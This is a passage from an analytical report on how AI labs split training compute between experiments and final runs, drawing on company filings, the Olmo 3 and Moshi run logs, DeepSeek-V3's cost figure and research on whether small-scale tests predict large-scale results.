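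Whether a training run counts as final can depend on a decision made after it ends. Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter model was a tool for experiments until a junior colleague persuaded Lin to release it. Under Epoch's method, the release would move the model's compute from experiments to final runs, even though the work itself hadn't changed. A lab that publishes many intermediate models will therefore appear to experiment less than one that keeps them private. Z.ai released six versions of its main GLM model in about 11 months, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The only difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is that GLM-5.3 had another month of post-training. A lab that releases fewer models might have treated GLM-5.2 as an intermediate version and never published it.

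The timing of a large run also affects the result. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, in the last quarter that Epoch counted. If OpenAI had abandoned the model instead, its final runs for 2024 would have made up about 2% of research compute, even though it had bought the same amount of compute. One year of data from each of three companies is too little to tell how typical any of those years was. Separating the compute used for synthetic data, failed runs and ablations requires a record of individual runs, such as the one for the open model Olmo 3.

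### Research budgets in 2025 and 2026

Newer accounts show how much the research budgets have grown, but not how the companies divided them between experiments and final runs.

OpenAI's research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between research and serving users, and that its commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 budget. That implies around $8 billion for research in 2025, consistent with the earlier projection, and about $25 billion in 2026 if the even split continues. Research took up nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so the share used for serving users has grown. OpenAI has postponed its listing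 until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so all its numbers still come from leaks, projections and estimates.

Anthropic filed a public prospectus in October 2026, which offers a check on figures of that kind. Working from press reports, Epoch had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, $6.8 billion in all. The prospectus puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The press-based total was thus only about 7% too low, which is some reason to trust the similar reports behind the OpenAI estimate. (Epoch's figure for Anthropic's expenses as a whole was further off, at $9.7 billion against $12.65 billion.)

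Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, up from at least $1.20 billion, or 52%, a year earlier. Internal use includes work unrelated to developing models, so research compute in the sense used here was somewhat lower. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides how much research gets. It told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has, so it gives up sales when it keeps compute for research, but it still gave research a larger share than the year before.

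None of this shows Anthropic's development share. For final runs to have made up half of the $5.93 billion at the rates in the worked example, Anthropic would have had to put more than 10^27 FLOP into models it released. That is over 20 times Epoch's high estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which would raise that requirement further. But the largest models have grown a great deal since 2024, so the comparison gives reason to doubt that final runs took half, without ruling it out.

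MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports research and development expenses of $252.8 million in 2025, up from $189.0 million, and attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D expenses of $296.9 million for those six months, more than in all of 2025 and up from $124.3 million in the first half of that year. These expenses include salaries, but MiniMax's entire staff cost $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, so at least $228 million of the R&D spending went to other things, of which cloud computing is likely by far the largest. The company has also begun to buy equipment, the cost of which will enter its R&D expenses only gradually.

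Z.ai's R&D expenses were RMB 3.18 billion (about $440 million) in 2025 and RMB 2.13 billion ($317 million) in the first half of 2026, a third more than in the first half of 2025. Subtracting staff costs in the same way leaves at least $245 million for other R&D expenses.

These figures allow a direct comparison of research compute, without the cost of serving users. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about 3.5 times as much on compute for research and internal use as MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all R&D. In the first half of 2026 the ratio was almost ten, even though both Chinese companies were raising their research budgets quickly. The true gaps in research compute may be wider, because the Chinese figures include salaries, or narrower, because Anthropic's include internal use and the Chinese ones leave out purchases of equipment. But those distortions were present in both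 years, so they can hardly explain the near-tripling of the ratio.

### What a change in the budget can show

Changes in a budget show where managers put additional compute, so they are better evidence of the value of one more experiment than average shares are. The clearest case is OpenAI in 2025, which had nearly twice the research compute of the year before but probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than it had for GPT-4.5's. Even if the two runs had cost the same, GPT-5's would have been only about 4% of the projected $9 billion.

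Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. With new post-training methods for reasoning models, OpenAI could match a model's performance using about a tenth of the pre-training compute, by Epoch's rough estimate. Applying those methods at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have required a lot of testing and more training data of the right kind. Epoch thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the experiment compute for this, because competitors were pressing it to release something. If so, a shortage of experiment compute limited the size of the final run even at one of the richest labs. Claims (b) and (c) would then be harder to separate than they appear, because some of the loss from running fewer experiments would show up as smaller final runs.

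This is an inference from outside the company, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. Epoch acknowledges one possible motive, that a smaller model is cheaper to serve to hundreds of millions of users. Epoch also expected the next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI may have favored experiments only while the new methods were immature.

MiniMax's founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, told investors when presenting the 2025 results that success in AI depends on how fast a company's models improve rather than on how much computing power it deploys, and that this "comes down to R&D efficiency", according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. MiniMax went on to more than double its R&D spending in the first half of 2026, so it evidently did not regard its efficiency as a substitute for more compute. The increase is compatible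 with Yan's claim, since a lab that learns more from each experiment has more reason to pay for the next one.

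## What logs of training runs show

Logs of individual training runs can separate uses of compute that company accounts combine, but few labs let outsiders see them. The most detailed records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit that publishes its Olmo language models with their data and code, and from Kyutai, a privately funded lab in Paris that built the speech model Moshi. Final training runs took 18% of the measured compute at Ai2 and less than 4% at Kyutai, so claim (a) holds for both projects.

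The researchers who analysed these records wanted to measure environmental impact, so they counted how long chips ran but not what anyone learned from each run. Both projects were also far from the frontier. Olmo 3, the larger of the two, took 8.34 million GPU-hours in all, less than a tenth of what GPT-4.5's final run alone would have taken, using the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

### Olmo 3 by stage of training

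Ai2 released Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) divides the models' compute by stage of training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. Mid-training continues this on a much smaller set of text rich in mathematics and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses two sets of chips, one to generate the model's attempts at tasks and the other to update the model.

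| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| RL, writing attempts | 80 | 830 | 91.3% |
| RL, updating the model | 36 | 467 | 92.9% |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

A stage can have a high development share and still use little of the total development compute. DPO has one of the highest shares because its final runs are tiny, but it took only 1% of all development compute. Pretraining, which has the lowest share, took 41%, and pretraining and mid-training together took three quarters.

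Each stage has its own data and settings, so it needs its own experiments. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 ran SFT for the 32-billion-parameter Think model at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and then merged the models from two of those runs. The other two runs, which used about 18,000 GPU-hours, only showed that their learning rates were worse. Ettinger and colleagues explain that theory offers less guidance for post-training, especially for RL, so the team has to search for the best settings again for each base model. Testing one stage also required runs of the next, because Ai2 judged candidate mid-training data partly by how well the model responded to post-training.

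*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's earlier accounting, found that development had about 50% of the impact of the final runs, which makes it about a third of the total by energy. Development was 41% of the total by GPU-hours, and that share had doubled by Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues, who treat the earlier 50% as a share of the total, believe the share rose because Olmo 3 had more cycles of development. They count at least six major cycles in Olmo 3 and one in a project that only does pretraining.

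Post-training can't account for much of that increase, because Olmo 3's development share would still be 79% without SFT, DPO and RL. The earlier accounting already included mid-training experiments, so most of the rise must come from other changes in how Ai2 develops its base models or in what it counted. For example, the earlier experiments were spread over at least seven released models, while Olmo 3 has only two base models.

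RL may matter more in future because each experiment uses a lot of compute. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote over 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and the chips that update the model were idle about three quarters of the time while attempts finished. Ai2 used 1.3 million GPU-hours on RL development, more than it used to train the final 32-billion-parameter base model. A lab that moves from ordinary chat models to reasoning models will therefore be able to run fewer RL experiments on the same chips.

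These figures exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. Ai2 generated that data on a government supercomputer, using 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips that Morrison and colleagues consider too different from Nvidia's H100s to add to the total. The AMD chips drew about a third as much power as H100s. If an AMD GPU-hour is worth a third of an H100-hour, synthetic data took about 16% of the combined total, ordinary experiments 69% and final runs 15%. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that synthetic data took a modest share of the compute outside final runs.

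The power that chips draw is also evidence of whether they do less work in experiments than in final runs. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so chips drew about 8% less power per hour in development than in final runs. The difference would have been much larger if they had been idle for most of development. However, power is only a rough guide to how much arithmetic a chip does. The chips generating attempts in RL drew nearly as much power as those in pretraining, although generating text uses far less of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

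### What Kyutai's runs were for

Kyutai spent nine months developing Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and had few earlier models to copy. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs. The logs cover everything except the language model inside Moshi, for which Kyutai supplied only totals. Altogether, the project took 3.26 million GPU-hours.

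Designing the models and tuning their settings took 71% of the compute, including work on directions that Kyutai later abandoned. Ablations and safety analyses took 11%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and final training less than 4%. López-Rauhut and colleagues count a run as failed if it performed so badly that the team couldn't use it to choose settings, for instance because of a bug. They count a run as design if it tested a reasonable idea that turned out not to work well.

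Kyutai discarded 1,472 failed runs, or 42% of the total, but they averaged only about 220 GPU-hours each. Its 80 ablation runs averaged about 4,500 GPU-hours each and together used slightly more compute than all the failures. Researchers usually stop a failing run early, whereas an ablation has to run long enough to give a fair comparison.

The same imbalance runs through the whole project. Leaving out the language model, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute. The 19 largest, about 0.5% of all runs, used 30% and averaged about 44,000 GPU-hours each. Judging by the shares that López-Rauhut and colleagues report, the final pretraining run of the main Moshi model that Kyutai released took about the same.

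Ai2 could test at a smaller scale in the work that the 2025 accounting covers. Its 375 development runs with 7-billion-parameter models each used, on average, about a three-hundredth of the energy of the final OLMo 2 run of that size. Morrison and colleagues don't give the size of individual runs, so a few may have been much larger. But the low average fits an explanation that López-Rauhut and colleagues offer for why Moshi took so much compute to develop. Developers of language models can draw on years of work on predicting how large models will perform from small ones. Little such work exists for models that take in speech and answer in speech, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at full scale.

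### New methods and familiar ones

Moshi combines four models of varying novelty. The main model, which takes in and produces speech, was the most novel, though it started from a fairly standard language model. A tokenizer converts sound into units that the main model can process, and a data generator turns written scripts into spoken conversations for training. The table shows Kyutai's total compute as a multiple of the final run's compute, calculated from the shares that López-Rauhut and colleagues report.

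| Model and stage | Total compute as a multiple of the final run |
|---|---|
| Language model | 6.5 |
| Data generator, post-training | 9 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 12 |
| Main model, pretraining | 26 |
| Main model, fine-tuning | 50 |
| Main model, post-training | about 110 |
| Tokenizer | about 110 |

For the main model as a whole, the multiple is about 40. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference between 6.5 and 40 to novelty. A team building a standard language model mostly has to find good settings for a design that others have shown to work, but a team building a new kind of model also has to find the design. Kyutai used a quarter of the project's compute on early exploration, before it had settled on a general approach.

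The best evidence for this explanation is the data generator, a variant of the main model with slightly different post-training and fine-tuning. Kyutai developed it after the main model, and the multiple for post-training fell from about 110 for the main model to 9 for the generator. Because the same lab did nearly the same work both times, differences in skill or record-keeping can't explain much of the fall. Kyutai could reuse what it had already learned, and another lab that learned the same lessons from a publication might save compute in a similar way.

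The tokenizer is an exception. López-Rauhut and colleagues class it with the language model as one of the more standard parts, yet its multiple is among the highest. This is probably because a multiple also depends on the size of the final run. If the final run uses little compute, even a moderate number of experiments will use many times as much, as with DPO at Ai2. This could also inflate the figures for the main model's post-training and fine-tuning. It matters less for pretraining, where the final run was large and the multiple was still 26, four times that of the language model. Part of that 26 comes from ablations that Kyutai ran for its publication. If all the compute for ablations and safety analyses had gone to pretraining, excluding it would lower the multiple to about 18.

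Novel research probably takes more compute, though one project can't show how much more. Kyutai was also a new lab, and López-Rauhut and colleagues point out that it had to build everything from scratch. An established lab starts a project with the results of earlier ones, whose compute rarely appears in the new project's total. Some of the compute that Kyutai seems to have used because its work was novel may have gone to learning what other labs already knew from work done before their logs begin.

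If the effect is real, cutting experiment compute hurts some research much more than other research. A lab that trains familiar kinds of models could manage with a few times the compute of its final run, while a lab that wants to invent a new kind may need dozens of times as much. This gives compute-poor labs another reason, besides the risk of failure, to prefer problems that others have already solved.

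### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a widely cited training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours used for training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

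DeepSeek's figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the size of the model and the amount of training text to estimate that training took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% less than DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price per operation.

However, the figure leaves out part of the cost of developing the model. Ai2 published a similar figure for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, and note that this mostly reflects applying a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models. At the same price, all 8.34 million GPU-hours in the later accounting would cost $16.7 million, six times as much, although that total also covers the other released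 models.

If DeepSeek-V3 had Olmo 3's development share, the whole project would have cost about $31 million at DeepSeek's assumed price, or about $140 million with Moshi's share. DeepSeek may well have needed less than Moshi's share implies, because it had already validated V3's attention mechanism and basic layout in DeepSeek-V2. But V3 also introduced new methods, including large-scale training with 8-bit numbers, which make arithmetic faster but less precise. The technical report presents ablations of several of these methods, so DeepSeek certainly ran experiments that the $5.576 million figure excludes.

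DeepSeek's total also depends on which other models are counted toward V3. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's final compute, compared with 9% for Olmo 3. One reason is that DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, whose training isn't included in the 0.2%. Adding the research for V2 and R1 gives a much larger total than counting only the experiments for V3 itself. Either way, the $5.576 million figure doesn't show that DeepSeek needed little compute for research.

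### How far the projects could have shrunk

Ai2 and Kyutai had very little compute by the standards of the leading companies. Ai2 dedicated 1,024 H100s to Olmo 3's final training, and Kyutai used an average of about 500 GPUs. They still put most of their compute into experiments and trained modest final models, as Xu recommends, so a shortage of compute doesn't have to lower the share used for experiments. It could still reduce the number of experiments, but neither study compares its project with one that had fewer chips.

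The logs give an upper limit on the delay from having fewer GPUs. Olmo 3's 8.34 million GPU-hours would have kept 1,024 GPUs busy for 11 months. With half as many GPUs, Ai2 could have done the same runs in 22 months, if each run still fit on the smaller cluster. The delay would have been shorter if Ai2 could have dropped or shrunk some runs without harm.

Kyutai ran most of its ablations and safety analyses after training the final model, so skipping them would not have changed Moshi's performance, though other researchers would have learned less and the release might have been less safe. López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend debugging on smaller models and watching expensive runs more closely. If Kyutai had skipped the ablations and safety analyses and halved the compute for debugging and failed runs, it would have saved 18% of its compute. It might have saved a little more on periodic tests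 during training, which took 10% of the compute including validation. Savings like these could make up for a cut in compute of about a fifth.

But a tenfold cut would have forced Kyutai to choose, like Lab B, between smaller tests and fewer of them. It would have left 326,000 GPU-hours, of which the final runs needed about 125,000. The rest would have been enough for four or five more runs as large as the final pretraining run. Alternatively, Kyutai could have kept nearly all the runs below one GPU-month, which make up 87% of all runs and took about 310,000 GPU-hours, but then it couldn't have trained the final models.

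The harm from losing runs depends on what they would have taught, which even the people who run an experiment can find hard to judge. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes seven experiments on learning rates at Ai2, which found virtually no difference between two of the settings, either in how well the model predicted text or on nine other tests. On that evidence, Ai2 could have skipped the comparison, but when the team trained with both settings on data chosen for mathematics, the model with the higher learning rate scored 2.8 points better on a test of school mathematics. The team considered this result interesting but not yet dependable, and wrote that it needed more study.

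## How far small experiments can stand in for large ones

A lab short of chips can shrink its experiments, as Lab B could, and how much it loses by doing so depends on how often a small test gives the same result as a large one. For choices about pretraining data and training settings, the results match most of the time, at least up to the sizes researchers have checked. Small tests are less dependable for reinforcement learning, and they greatly understate the benefit of at least one change, the Transformer, which later turned out to matter more than most others combined.

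### Predicting a large model from several small ones

Researchers compare training methods mainly by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and that the pattern holds over more than seven orders of magnitude, as *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) recounts. Such a curve is called a scaling law, and a common form is

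L = E + A × C^−α

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the training method.

To use a scaling law, a team trains proxy models at several sizes, usually increasing the amount of text in step with the number of parameters. It fits E, A and α to the results and extends the curve to the compute of the run it is planning. To choose between two methods, it fits a curve for each and compares them at that compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 from training Transformers of up to 29 million parameters. On that curve, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above E by about 19%.

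A change that only lowers A saves the same fraction of compute at every size, so a team can measure its value with one small test. A change that raises α saves more compute the larger the run, so the team needs tests at several sizes to detect the effect. Even then, a small error in the estimate of α becomes a large error in the prediction when the team extends the curve over several orders of magnitude.

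### Carrying settings over from small models

The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and a hyperparameter sweep at full size would multiply the compute needed for the final run. Maximal update parametrization (µP) lets a team sweep on a narrow model and copy the best settings to a wide one. It sets each layer's initial weight scale and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one training step changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one. According to *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, settings found on a model of about 40 million parameters worked for one with 6.7 billion, using roughly 7% extra compute.

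µP deals with width but doesn't tell a team how to adjust the learning rate when it trains on more text. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, looked for a rule that covers both. They work mostly at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and trained 3,700 models with different sizes, amounts of text and settings. Their result, which they call Step Law, is a pair of formulas for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text:

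learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues had kept that case out of the fit as a test. They trained 120 models of this size with different settings, and the loss at the predicted settings was within 0.09% of the best they found. Settings from older formulas gave losses 0.4% to 1% above the best. These small differences matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, lowering the loss by 1% at 10^17 FLOP takes about 22% more compute.

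Li and colleagues used nearly a million H800 GPU-hours, about a third of what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's final training. A lab with 1,000 GPUs would need six weeks to repeat the study, but anyone can now use the formulas for free. The formulas save the most compute when a lab uses familiar methods. As *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* points out, the best learning rate depends directly on the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters) and on how the learning rate changes during training. A lab that invents a new optimizer therefore has to run a new sweep, which fits Kyutai's logs, where novel work took more experiments than standard work.

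### Choosing data with hundreds of tiny models

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as science pages, news and code, and their proportions affect what the model can do. Nobody can train a large model on every possible mixture, so a common solution is to train hundreds of tiny models, each on a different random mixture, and fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions. The team then trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted score.

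Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, improved this method and published what every part of the work took on Nvidia GH200 chips.

| Model size | Training text (tokens) | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 |
| 60 million | 2 billion | 0.7 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | about 1,700 |

To choose among mixtures of 24 topics, Baniecki and colleagues trained 512 proxy models with 30 million parameters each. This took about 100 GPU-hours, less than half as much as one run at a billion parameters. For 288 finer categories of the same text, they trained 1,024 proxies with 60 million parameters each, which took about 700 GPU-hours, three times as much as the billion-parameter run. They argue that proxies take a smaller share of compute when the final model is larger, and estimate that 512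 of the smallest proxies would take only 4% as much compute as training a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens.

That 4% is probably optimistic. When they optimized data for a 4-billion-parameter model that had to write code and do mathematics, they used proxies with 100 million parameters because they worried that smaller ones couldn't handle such tasks. Each proxy had a newer design and took 2.6 GPU-hours to train, so all 512 took about 1,300 GPU-hours, more than three quarters of what it takes to train a 4-billion-parameter model once on 80 billion tokens. If harder skills need larger proxies, the saving is smaller for the skills that labs now care about most.

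The whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours. Proxy models used about 6,600 of these and large models about 25,000, because Baniecki and colleagues had to train a large model for every mixture they wanted to check. Preliminary work and failed jobs took roughly 17,000. A lab that trusted the published method could skip most of this work and train only the proxy models.

LinMix improves on earlier methods by changing which mixtures the tiny models train on. Earlier methods drew mixtures at random, and with 288 categories nearly all of them had to stay close to the natural proportions of the text. The tiny models performed so similarly that their results were of little use for fitting the formula. LinMix gives each category either its maximum share or nothing, except for one category that takes up the remainder. With 512 tiny models, it predicted results better than random sampling did with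 1,024. On ARC, a test of school science, a billion-parameter model trained on the mixture chosen with LinMix from the 288 categories scored 51%, compared with 45% for the best earlier method and 44% for the natural proportions. A lab short of chips can thus make up for some of the shortage by designing better experiments.

Poorly designed small experiments can also make the large model worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 21% with the natural proportions. RegMix, an earlier method that also uses proxies, chose a mixture that lowered the score to 13.5%, while LinMix's mixture raised it to 34%. A lab that relied on RegMix here would have scored higher by skipping the proxies and keeping the natural proportions, though each figure comes from a single large run, so some of the difference may be noise.

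### How often the small test picks the right winner

A large model can turn out well even if the small tests chose the wrong option, because one of the rejected options might have been better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Ai2, tested the rejected options too. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. They could then check, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at a billion parameters.

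When Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 datasets in pairs, tests on models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They increased the training text in proportion to the parameters, so each small test takes only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, and testing all 25 datasets takes little more than half the compute of one such run. The errors are also likely to be the less serious ones, since small tests most easily confuse datasets that are nearly equally good. Even at a billion parameters, scores from repeated runs on the same data could have a standard deviation of two percentage points.

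Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for the test. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, each tenfold increase in compute between the 150-million-parameter tests and the full-size run added at most 12 percentage points on average. A lab that runs such tests with a tenth of the compute therefore makes somewhat more mistakes but still learns most of what it could from the larger tests. This is good evidence against the strongest form of claim (b), that research slows in proportion to experiment compute.

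The accuracy of these predictions varied widely between skills. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the ranking of datasets on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target run's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than chance until the experiments were nearly as large as the target run. They could not predict the ranking on code by counting correct answers, because small models hardly ever produced one. When they instead measured how much probability the small models gave to the correct answer, the accuracy of their predictions rose to about 80%. The same method did not help them predict which datasets would produce the most correct answers in mathematics.

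Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from models of several sizes. For the same compute, none picked the better dataset more often than a comparison at one size. In theory, scaling laws should do better whenever one dataset overtakes another as models grow. The researchers often saw the curves for different datasets cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

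All of this evidence concerns data, and it covers only models with up to a billion parameters. The step from Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter test model to a 7-billion-parameter model was no larger than the steps in DataDecide, so Qwen's researchers had good reason to trust such tests. But the largest DataDecide models took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP each, and a final run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP takes nearly 6,000 times as much. Nobody has published a comparable test at that scale, because it would require training dozens of models of that size just to find out which were worth training.

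### Reinforcement learning needs longer tests

Methods for predicting large runs are much newer in reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did much of their work at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

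R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the model's score at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method with a low ceiling can look best in a short test. In an invented example, two methods start from zero and have a B of 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 40% to 34%. They are tied at 9,000, and after 100,000 the second leads by 58% to just under 50%. Khatri and colleagues found real methods that did better with little compute but fell behind with more.

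Their remedy is to fit the curve to the early part of a run and compare the predicted ceilings. In their largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters. They also predicted a larger model's performance at 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000.

These predictions extend only two or three times as far as the data, within the same run, so they don't show that a small model can stand in for a large one. The tests also take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run because including them made the fits unstable. They screened ideas for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, since some choices made training break down beyond that point, and ran the final comparisons for 16,000 GPU-hours each. Three of those comparisons would take almost as many GPU-hours as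 the entire LinMix project, and would use faster chips.

Khatri and colleagues write that, without a reliable way to spot promising methods early, progress depends on large experiments that exclude most academic researchers. Chinese labs have far more compute than universities, but a lab with enough compute for five of these experiments learns much less than one with enough for fifty. Some of the most useful findings, once made, take hardly any extra compute to apply. For example, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

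### Innovations that gain with scale

All the methods above assume that small tests, or at least trends across them, can rank ideas correctly. The history of language models contains important exceptions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found that changes in scaling-law exponents contributed very little. If so, small tests would have given a fair picture of that progress. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains by experiment and reached a different conclusion.

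Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small Transformer, changing components such as the optimizer and the way the network encodes word order. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, the changes cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the separate tests greatly overstated the combined gain. Even after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they could explain a factor of only about 76.

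Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match a lower loss. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a ratio of 77. For 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

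The other exception is Kaplan and colleagues' advice, based on small experiments, that labs should use extra compute mostly to make models larger and much less to train them on more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a lab that followed the older advice would have wasted almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but would have used 3.7 times as much as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about seven times as much at 10^23. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, but also to how the team counted parameters and raised the learning rate at the start of training. Better small experiments might therefore have avoided much of the mistake.

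Gundlach and colleagues account for a total factor of 3,360 by 2023, and attribute 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes. The total is very uncertain, because it relies on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Judging by the sizes of their models, their largest Transformer runs took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so they extended the curves by a factor of about 65,000. With the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. The two changes still made up most of the gain in every variant they tried. But they tuned their LSTMs much less thoroughly than the field has tuned Transformers, and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says past progress has been conclusively shown to favour large scales, but experiments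 this small can't show that conclusively.

The same experiments support using small tests to judge most innovations. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and found nearly the same exponent, 0.093 against 0.089. They therefore treat those improvements as equally useful at every scale, although even this small difference, if it is real, would nearly double the modern design's advantage between 10^16 FLOP and the budgets of 2023. They also found the Transformer's steeper curve with only three days of final experiments on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. A lab with little compute thus has some chance of spotting an idea that becomes more useful with scale if it tests at several sizes.

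The danger is greater for ideas that do worse than existing methods at small scale. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at around 10^13 FLOP if they are extended well below the range of the data, and the LSTM would look better below that point. A modern idea might not overtake the existing method until 10^22 FLOP, so a lab that screens ideas at 10^19 FLOP would drop it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering such ideas, though nobody can count how many labs have lost this way.

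Innovations that help more at larger scale put labs with little compute at a disadvantage in another way, even if the labs know about them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the improvement such methods bring at a given budget can be substantially greater when that budget is larger. A lab with small final runs gains less from the Transformer than a lab with large ones, however many experiments it has run. That loss comes from the size of its final runs, so it counts against claim (c), that slower research is the greater loss.

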